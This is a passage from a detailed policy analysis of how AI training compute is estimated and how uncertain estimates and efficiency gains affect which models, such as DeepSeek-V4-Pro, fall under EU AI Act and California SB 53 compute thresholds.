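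Sonnet 4's figure puts it in the middle of the band. Opus 4's central estimate is above the US state threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for such guesses, is exactly at the threshold. The estimate therefore doesn't settle whether Opus 4 meets the American definition of a frontier model. It does support treating Opus 4 as a systemic-risk model in the EU, since even the bottom of the range is five times the European threshold.

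The evidence for Grok 3 is better because xAI and Elon Musk published details of its chips and training time. Epoch AI rates its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP as high-precision. Grok 3 is the first model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP in the dataset used in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, sixteen months after President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold. It scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1.

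The projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 comes from the same study. Its more cautious scenario yields about 10 and its most expansive about 80. The central scenario assumes that the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. Even if it does, the number of models above the threshold is weak evidence of whether the most capable ones are among them. Epoch AI points out that the models with the most compute have often not been the best. Grok 4 is a later example. Transformer reports that xAI spent around $500 million training it, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

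### The closed models of 2026

Neither the developers nor Epoch AI appear to have published a training-compute figure for any of the leading closed models of 2026. The Epoch AI list includes neither GPT-5 nor any model released in 2026. The newest entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which run to 3 December 2026, cover chips, spending and performance at work tasks. They include a test of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the capabilities index, but no estimate of their training compute.

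Indirect evidence suggests these models are above 10^26 FLOP. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon account for much of the total. By one estimate, it was increasing tenfold every four months, a pace Epoch AI thought developers could sustain for little more than a year. After that, better models would again require much larger budgets.

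Money is no longer an obstacle either. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 80 million H100-hours needed for 10^26 FLOP cost $160 million. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about sixty such runs. You's forecast that nobody would start a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027 is consistent with this, because such a run would use ten times as much compute.

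But the same reasoning would have seemed convincing in early 2025, when OpenAI could easily have afforded to train GPT-5 with more compute than GPT-4.5. Spending shows only how much compute a company could have used. It is reasonable to believe that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol took more than 10^26 FLOP, but outsiders cannot prove it, and there is no way to tell how much less compute K3 needed than the models it nearly matches.

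### When a company's best model is below the US threshold

If a company with $20 billion in revenue offers the most capable model in the world, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the company's obligations under California's SB 53 depend on what other models it has trained.

A developer that has never begun a training run above 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

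If the company has trained another model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a large frontier developer and must have a framework. The smaller model still isn't a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report. OpenAI would have been in this position if SB 53 had been in effect when GPT-5 came out, and if GPT-4.5 was above the threshold and GPT-5 below it. A company could also be in this position if it trained a very large model for internal use and sold only a smaller one distilled from it. It would have to tell the state about the risks of using the large model internally, but it would have fewer duties for the model the public uses.

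A model in this range may reach 10^26 FLOP as its developer keeps improving it, since reinforcement learning counts towards the total. For example, a base model might have used 5 × 10^25 operations, with reinforcement learning equal to 1% of that. If the reinforcement learning grew tenfold every four months, it would equal the pretraining after eight months and bring the total to 10^26. The developer would then have a frontier model without starting a larger pretraining run.

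Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers treat models in this band as frontier models anyway, because SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to include a compute figure. A company that publishes such a report may be obeying the law, being cautious because its total is close to the threshold, or continuing a practice that predates the law.

The large American developers did have such practices. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons, and OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5. Both companies were following their own policies, which depend on what a model can do in tests rather than on its training compute. Where SB 53 does not require such a policy, the company can change or drop it without breaking that law.

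## How uncertain estimates change which models are covered

Outsiders can misjudge which side of a threshold a model is on if the developer hasn't disclosed the inputs needed to estimate training compute, if the formula for estimating it leaves something out, or if people disagree about which compute the law counts.

Undisclosed inputs usually cause the largest errors. For example, the estimate for Kimi K3's pretraining more than doubles if one assumes Qwen3's token count instead of K2's. Even when the chip time is known, the estimate depends on utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, and borrows a figure from comparable models when a developer reports none. That range alone changes the result by a factor of 1.7. If the developer also doesn't disclose the number format, the chip's peak speed is uncertain too, because it is higher for 8-bit numbers than for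 16-bit ones.

Errors in the formula are smaller. Including attention raises DeepSeek-V3's total by 13% to 26%, depending on the counting method, and GLM-5's by up to 22%. The European Commission recommends the formula only for large dense models, and a footnote defines "large" as having significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input. Almost every language model meets this definition, since even a million-token input sets the bar at only about 83,000 parameters. The footnote should probably refer to the width of the network's layers, which is usually a few thousand, instead of the number of parameters. A provider can avoid the problem by counting the operations in its own training program.

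People would still disagree about what counts even if every developer published everything. For example, training programs often delete intermediate results of the forward pass to save memory, then compute them again during the backward pass. The Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight, so an estimate from chip time that includes it is a third higher than one from the formula.

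Two of the Commission's rules can also conflict. Compute that directly updates a model's parameters should count, but compute used to train a reward model need not, "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that DeepSeek trained jointly to write answers and to grade them. The compute used to train them as graders should count under the first rule but need not under the second.

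### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither tokens nor chip time, Epoch AI often infers a language model's training compute from its test results. This is benchmark imputation, and it has four steps:

1. Collect scores on benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GPQA, both for the model in question and for models with known compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates training compute to score. Epoch AI uses only models that perform at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family.
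3. Find the point on each curve that matches the model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

If C is training compute, s is the score as a fraction, and a and b are the fitted constants of a logistic curve, the second and third steps are

s = σ(a + b × log C), so log C = (ln(s / (1 − s)) − a) / b

Suppose a model's scores on three benchmarks correspond to 6 × 10^24, 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, though one of the three scores corresponds to a total below it.

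Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew, fitting the curves to the rest, and estimating the compute of the models it had left out. One test left out the whole Llama 3 family, whose sizes in the table follow from the true compute.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
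| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

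The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Of the five models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the method put two, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, above that threshold. Epoch AI itself calls such estimates "fairly speculative".

### Why imputation overstates the compute of efficient models

A fitted curve shows how much compute the comparison models needed for a given score. If a developer has better data or training methods, its model will score higher with the same compute, and anyone using the curve to estimate that compute will mistake the whole difference for extra compute.

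A small gain in a benchmark score can correspond to a large increase in training compute. According to Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. An improvement in method that adds 3.6 points therefore has about the same effect on the score as doubling compute. Denain also notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better than older ones.

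Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can be far off, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. It scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's tests, 9.2 points more than GPT-4o, whose compute Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, V3 should have used nearly six times as much as GPT-4o, or 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Calculating from its parameters and training tokens gives only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's procedure is less crude, since it uses many benchmarks and compares the new model only with efficient ones, but this can't remove the error when the new model is more efficient than all of them.

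Epoch AI did not impute a training compute figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and had probably needed less compute than its scores would suggest. It also excludes reasoning models, which include most of the leading models since early 2025, because part of their score comes from extra computation when answering. Imputation also cannot show whether a model is unusually efficient, because it starts from the assumption that the model isn't.

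### The chance that a model is on the other side

One can turn the size of an error into a chance that an estimate puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Assume that errors are log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be twice the true figure as half of it. If E is the estimate, T the threshold and s the standard deviation of the error in natural logarithms, then

chance that the true total exceeds T = 1 − Φ(ln(T / E) / s)

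where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a normal distribution the average error is about 0.8 standard deviations. An average factor of 2.2 is 0.79 in natural logarithms, which makes s about 0.99. For a model estimated at 3.3 × 10^24, ln(10 / 3.3) is 1.11, or 1.12 standard deviations, and 13% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

The last column of the table uses a 30% error, the size of the Commission's tolerance, as one standard deviation (s = 0.26).

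| Estimate (FLOP) | What would be wrong | Chance with imputation | Chance with a 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 | true total above 10^25 | 13% | about 0.001% |
| 5 × 10^24 | true total above 10^25 | 24% | 0.4% |
| 7.9 × 10^24 | true total above 10^25 | 41% | 18% |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | true total below 10^25 | 34% | 6% |

A model whose imputed estimate is half the threshold thus has roughly a one in four chance of actually being above it and legally covered. With good inputs, only models quite close to the threshold are in doubt. DeepSeek-V3 belongs in the last column because its estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP comes from published parameters, tokens and chip time. The 13% would apply to a closed model with the same estimate derived from benchmark scores.

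These percentages assume that nothing else is known about the model and that the method is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. Neither assumption is quite right. Five of the seven test estimates were too high, and the seven together were typically about 1.4 times too high. Correcting for that would reduce the 41% to a little over a quarter, though seven results are not much evidence for a correction. The standard deviation is also debatable. The factor of 2.2 matches the ordinary average of the seven errors, but calculating from their logarithms gives a standard deviation of 0.83 instead of 0.99, which would change the first three chances in the imputation column to 9%, 20% and 39%.

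The 30% error can also be interpreted in more than one way. If the Commission means a range that contains the true figure 90% of the time, the 18% falls to 7%. If it means the maximum error, no model with an estimate below 7.7 × 10^24 can be above the threshold.

### Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 33 models as probably above 10^25 FLOP, counting only those publicly disclosed by mid-2025. It identified another 22 that it believes are below that level but can't confidently rule out. If all 22 were above it, the count would rise by two-thirds, to 55.

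To find models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched the recent releases of companies with enough chips to train one, the leaderboards of well-known benchmarks, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. On the leaderboards it looked for language models that matched the weakest of three models known to exceed the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers it examined every model that scored above those known to be just under the threshold. Epoch AI is therefore likely to examine a capable model closely, but it could miss a weak one that an obscure company trained with a lot of compute.

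Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, and none of the nine is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Fourteen are low-precision and ten are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no numerical estimate. They include o1 and o3, which Epoch AI lists because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. They also include the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo 2 and Veo 3, from Google. Epoch AI compared video generators with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and inferred that a generator people preferred to Movie Gen had probably used more compute if its developer had enough chips.

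For seven entries, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the training compute estimate comes wholly or mainly from benchmark imputation. Given the error in Epoch AI's own test of this method, the expected number of these models below 10^25 FLOP is about one. Other evidence, such as Anthropic's statement about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, makes some of them more likely to be above 10^25 than the test error alone implies.

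Six more models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of a fifth could remove any of them. Inflection-2.5, from the American company Inflection, is on the list only because of a judgement call. Inflection said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 for its previous model, Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 scored better, so Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much.

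The list has no legal force. A provider must notify the Commission based on its own records, which may show a different total.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, on 24 April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The standard approximation gives

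6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a tenth of the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The model would exceed the EU threshold if post-training added slightly more than 3% to that compute, or if pretraining included slightly more than a trillion additional tokens.

Because the gap is so narrow, details that hardly matter for other models become important, such as the developer's rounding. If "49 billion" means anything from 48.5 to 49.5 billion, and "33 trillion" anything from 32.5 to 33.5 trillion, the result lies between 9.5 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

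Attention adds to the computation that V4-Pro's parameters require. In every layer, the model compares each token in full detail with only the last 128 tokens. It also compares the token with compressed summaries of earlier text, which each cover 4 tokens in about half of the layers and 128 in the others. One comparison takes about 262,000 operations in the forward pass (4 × 128 attention heads × 512 numbers), and three times as many with the backward pass included. For 128 tokens and 61 layers, this comes to 6.1 billion operations per token, 2% of what the parameters require. If every text filled the 4,096 tokens that DeepSeek used at the start of training, comparisons with the summaries would add another 4%.

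| Possible adjustment | Effect on 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Rounding of parameters and tokens | up to 2.5 × 10^23 either way |
| Table of token vectors, which the model looks up without multiplying | −1.8 × 10^23 |
| Attention to the last 128 tokens | +2.0 × 10^23 |
| Attention to summaries of earlier text | up to +4.1 × 10^23 |
| Post-training equal to a tenth of pretraining | +9.7 × 10^23 |

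The gap to the 10^25 FLOP threshold is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Excluding rounding and post-training, these adjustments put the total between 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek later trained on longer texts, of up to a million tokens, which would add somewhat more attention compute.

DeepSeek had trouble keeping V4-Pro's training stable and sometimes returned to an earlier saved state of the model. The steps it discarded don't contribute to the final parameters, so a provider could reasonably leave them out of its compute estimate. If those steps used a little over a trillion tokens, that choice alone could also decide whether V4-Pro exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

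### Whether V4-Pro's teachers count

The main uncertainty is in post-training, because DeepSeek did much of it on specialist models that were then used as teachers for V4-Pro. DeepSeek made each specialist by fine-tuning the base model and then applying reinforcement learning. It then distilled the specialists into one model, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for V3.2.

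In this method, on-policy distillation, the student model generates an answer, and a teacher model suited to the subject calculates the probability of every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student therefore learns from its own answers, including its mistakes.

The Commission's exemption for teacher models covers the training of the specialists, so a provider that relies on it is following the guidelines. A good argument for changing the guidelines is that the specialists exist only to improve V4-Pro, and the Act's recital covers all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities. The same reinforcement learning would have counted if DeepSeek had applied it to V4-Pro directly. The exemption would not have covered this compute if DeepSeek had started the student from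 a specialist's parameters or from an average of several specialists' parameters, because the compute used to produce reused parameters counts.

The distillation itself should count in any case. For each token of an answer, the student uses about two operations per active parameter to generate it and six to train on it, and the teacher uses two to evaluate it. If the teacher is as large as the student, the total is 490 billion operations per token. About 600 billion such tokens, less than 2% of the number used in pretraining, would bring the total compute to the threshold. DeepSeek hasn't said how many tokens it used for distillation.

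If the teacher models' training compute counted, and all post-training came to a tenth of pretraining, the lower limit DeepSeek gave for V3.2, the total would be 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. Even without the teachers, V4-Pro more likely than not exceeds the 10^25 threshold, since attention and a moderate amount of distillation would be enough. But DeepSeek could defend an estimate of, say, 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be within the Commission's 30% tolerance unless the true total were above 1.27 × 10^25.

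DeepSeek has not published a figure for V4's training compute that would settle this. The pretraining and post-training sections of *DeepSeek-V4* give no total in FLOP or GPU-hours, although DeepSeek reported GPU-hours for V3. The separate technical documentation that DeepSeek (2026) issued for V4 in April covers architecture, licence, intended uses and data, but not training compute, training time or training chips. It calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model", which is the AI Act's term. It also lists model dependencies as "N/A", so V3's compute presumably doesn't count towards V4's.

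DeepSeek replaced the preview with a finished version on 13 August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The finished version scores 42.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 37.7% for the preview, which suggests more post-training. Any such training adds to the total compute, so the finished version is more likely than the preview to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

### V4-Pro's performance

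DeepSeek published these scores, among others, for the preview at its highest reasoning effort. They are percentages, except for the two ratings. The other three models were among the leading closed ones at the time.

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
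| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 3206 | – | 3168 | 3052 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work), rating | 1554 | 1619 | 1674 | 1314 |

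V4-Pro leads in one row and is last in two. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek judges that the model trails the most advanced models by about three to six months on reasoning. On 30 programming tasks from the company's daily work, it solved 67%, against 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning, a difference of one task. DeepSeek ran these tests itself and computed the Codeforces rating from 14 contests it selected, so the results need some caution, particularly the narrow Codeforces lead.

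The August version did better, scoring 62.7% on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE, again according to DeepSeek. Moonshot reported scores of 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 67.0% for GPT-5.5.

V4-Flash, the smaller model, took about a quarter as much pretraining compute as V4-Pro, but it comes within two points of V4-Pro on GPQA Diamond (88.1%) and within three on Humanity's Last Exam (34.8%). It trails by much more on short factual questions (34.1%) and command-line tasks (56.9%). At least for reasoning, you can tell very little about V4-Pro's abilities from whether its training compute was slightly above or slightly below 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's duties would still differ considerably between the two cases, because it distributes V4 under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, and the exemption for open models doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

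### Research compute outside the final run

All the estimates so far are for training a finished model. In March 2026, Epoch AI compared the cost of final training runs with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
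| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from the documents for their January 2026 stock-market listings. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' training compute, an assumed utilisation and an assumed rental price per GPU-hour. It matched each period of spending with the models released a quarter later.

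MiniMax's higher share depends largely on Hailuo 02, a video model that Epoch AI estimates cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, though the total spending used in that calculation still includes research for them. Z.ai's figure excludes the cost of hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

Final runs clearly make up less than half of these companies' compute budgets. But these shares measure spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If chips doing other research perform half as many operations per dollar as chips in final runs, Z.ai's ratio implies 3.6 FLOP of other work for each FLOP in a final run. If the law counted all of that work and divided it among the released models in proportion to their final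 runs, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The choice of which compute to count can therefore matter more than the typical error in estimating compute from benchmark scores. The Commission has settled most of this question by excluding exploratory research. But the remaining spending also pays for synthetic data, and compute used to generate private synthetic data does count. None of the three companies has said how much of its budget goes to this, so an outsider who adds up the published training stages could miss a substantial part of the legal total.

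### What the Commission can ask for

The Commission can require information that developers keep from the public. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. That should cover the provider's own estimate of its training compute and the records behind it. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff and that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

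The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, within a month of acquiring them. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent the first requests on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients.

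One group of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other asked more than 30 companies for a detailed summary of their training content and an account of how they comply with copyright law. These companies had not published such a summary or joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Mondaq's description of the two groups doesn't mention training compute.

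Chinese companies were among those that received requests, and the Commission was reviewing more than 30 replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai received a request. Receiving one doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

It is also unclear how binding the requests were. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says such requests are legally binding in general, but that nobody has to answer a simple request about AI systems, which the Act treats separately from models. A company that does answer can be fined for giving wrong or misleading information.

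To settle V4-Pro's status, the Commission would need only a few facts from DeepSeek: the operations or GPU-hours in pretraining, the number of tokens in the distillation stage, the parameters the student started from, and the compute used for private synthetic data. But a provider of a qualifying open model below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, so the Commission would have to rely on its power to request further information before it knew whether the full duties applied.

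## Why less compute now buys the same capability

DeepSeek-V3 scores almost nine points higher than Llama 3.1 405B on Epoch AI's index, with less than a tenth of the training compute. A difference of that size has several causes. Developers have improved model architectures, training procedures and data, and many also train on the outputs of stronger models.

### Methods that need fewer operations

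V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This 18-fold difference overstates the saving, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3. The fair comparison is with a dense model of equal quality. In DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMoE*, a sparse model with 16 billion parameters did about as well as a dense model with 7 billion trained on the same text, and needed about 40% of the computation. At that ratio, a dense model as good as V3 would have taken about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. V3 is sparser than the model in that test and probably saves more, so its dense equivalent might well have exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

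The sparser a model already is, the less compute further sparsity saves. Kimi K2 sends each token through 8 of 384 sub-networks. In Moonshot's experiments, using 8 of 64 took 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same prediction error, while using 8 of 256, as V3 does, took only 1.15 times as much.

Moonshot also trained K2 with a newer optimiser, Muon. An optimiser is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the change across its directions, so that a few directions don't dominate. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned both optimisers more carefully and found a much smaller advantage for methods of this kind, 1.4-fold for a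 model with 100 million parameters and only 1.1-fold for one with 1.2 billion. K2's pretraining took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so with AdamW it might have taken between 3.3 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 threshold.

Better data lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens. Moonshot compared two ways of training on the same encyclopaedic text, using about the same number of tokens for each. Training on the original wording ten times gave a score of 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while training on ten different rephrasings gave 28.9%.

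Reinforcement learning for reasoning brought the largest saving. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, it let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. The saving was so large because developers had hardly used the method before, and that has changed. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. These are shares of the companies' total compute, so they don't give the split for any one model. But once a model's post-training takes as much compute as its pretraining, tripling the post-training compute doubles the total, so a developer can't repeat the tenfold saving in the same way.

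One shouldn't multiply all these factors together. Developers measured them on models of different sizes, against different baselines, and usually on their own inventions.

### Savings in cost that leave the total unchanged

Other improvements make training cheaper or faster without reducing the number of operations. The clearest example is V3's 8-bit arithmetic, which saved chip time.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Several of them only do the same mathematics more efficiently. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention in small blocks so that the chip doesn't have to keep moving intermediate results to and from slower memory. It produces the same result as ordinary attention but performs some extra operations, because it recomputes intermediate values in the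 backward pass instead of storing them. ZeRO, another of the 36, saves memory by dividing the optimiser's state among many chips.

Such savings can push a model over a threshold. If a company's budget buys 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a new technique makes its chips one and a half times as fast, the same budget now buys 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By contrast, a better optimiser lets the company reach the same quality with less total compute, although many companies will use that saving to train a better model.

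### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers express the combined effect of better methods as a yearly factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls. If that factor is r, the time until something that took 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25 is

t = ln 10 / ln r (in years)

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 | 2.1 years |
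| Epoch AI, December 2025 | about 6, with wide uncertainty | 1.3 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2025, lower figure | 16 | 10 months |
| The same, upper figure | 60 | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Their data end before reasoning models appeared, and a measure of text prediction would not capture most of what reinforcement learning adds. Their estimate was also uncertain, ranging from roughly 2 to 5 times a year. Barnett uses 3 as the current rate. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so there may be no single rate for all models.

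The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once another developer has reached it. This should be faster than progress at the frontier, because the first developer often uses more compute than necessary, and later developers know the capability is possible, can read about some of the methods and can train on the first model's outputs.

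For a legal threshold, catching up is the relevant process, at least in the first year or two after a new capability appears. The comparison between Llama 3.1 405B and V3 fits MIRI's range. V3 used 11.5 times less compute eight months later, equivalent to a factor of 39 a year, and is also the better model. But this comparison pairs an unusually efficient developer with a less efficient one, which can greatly distort the rate. For example, Grok 3 and V3 had similar scores despite a hundredfold difference in compute, and they came out within weeks of each other, too close together for yearly progress to explain the difference.

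The compute needed for a fixed level of capability can't keep falling at the high rates for long. If it fell 16-fold a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would drop from an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^21 in three years. That is enough to train a model with 300 million parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens, and no model that small comes close to GPT-4's breadth of knowledge. At 3-fold a year, the requirement would drop to 8 × 10^23, which is plausible because Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B probably took about that much and is far more capable than GPT-4.

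Even the slowest rate is fast for a threshold fixed in law. The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023.

### Training small models on R1's outputs

Distillation contributes to these gains by relying on compute that others used to train a teacher model. Strictly, the term means training a student model on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. It now also covers training on the teacher's written answers, which are normally all a rival can obtain.

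In the best-documented experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written with R1. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis lists the scores, in per cent. The compute column is a separate calculation that assumes Alibaba pretrained every size on 18 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
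|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student took as much compute as its teacher and scores lower on every test, so distillation didn't produce a more efficient model than R1. It did save compute compared with training the Qwen models to the same level without R1. Epoch AI concludes that they would have needed several times more pretraining to reach their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude more to reach their MATH scores. It doubts the MATH estimate because it is so far from the GPQA one. MATH is also a poor measure at this level,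 since the scores of the three larger students differ by only 1.5 points while their compute differs almost fivefold.

DeepSeek isolated the effect better by training a small model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, in two ways. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on examples of R1's reasoning.

Fine-tuning also took very little compute. At about 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples come to 4 billion tokens. Generating them with R1 takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes 8 × 10^20, for a total of 0.03% of the student's pretraining compute. The EU guidelines do not require the student's total to include the 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1, even though the examples would not exist without R1.

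DeepSeek's paper describes this experiment as ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, while Epoch AI treats it as distillation in the strict sense, with access to R1's probabilities. If the paper is right, the result is more relevant to rivals than Epoch AI assumes, because anyone who can collect enough of a model's full answers, including the reasoning, can fine-tune another model on them.

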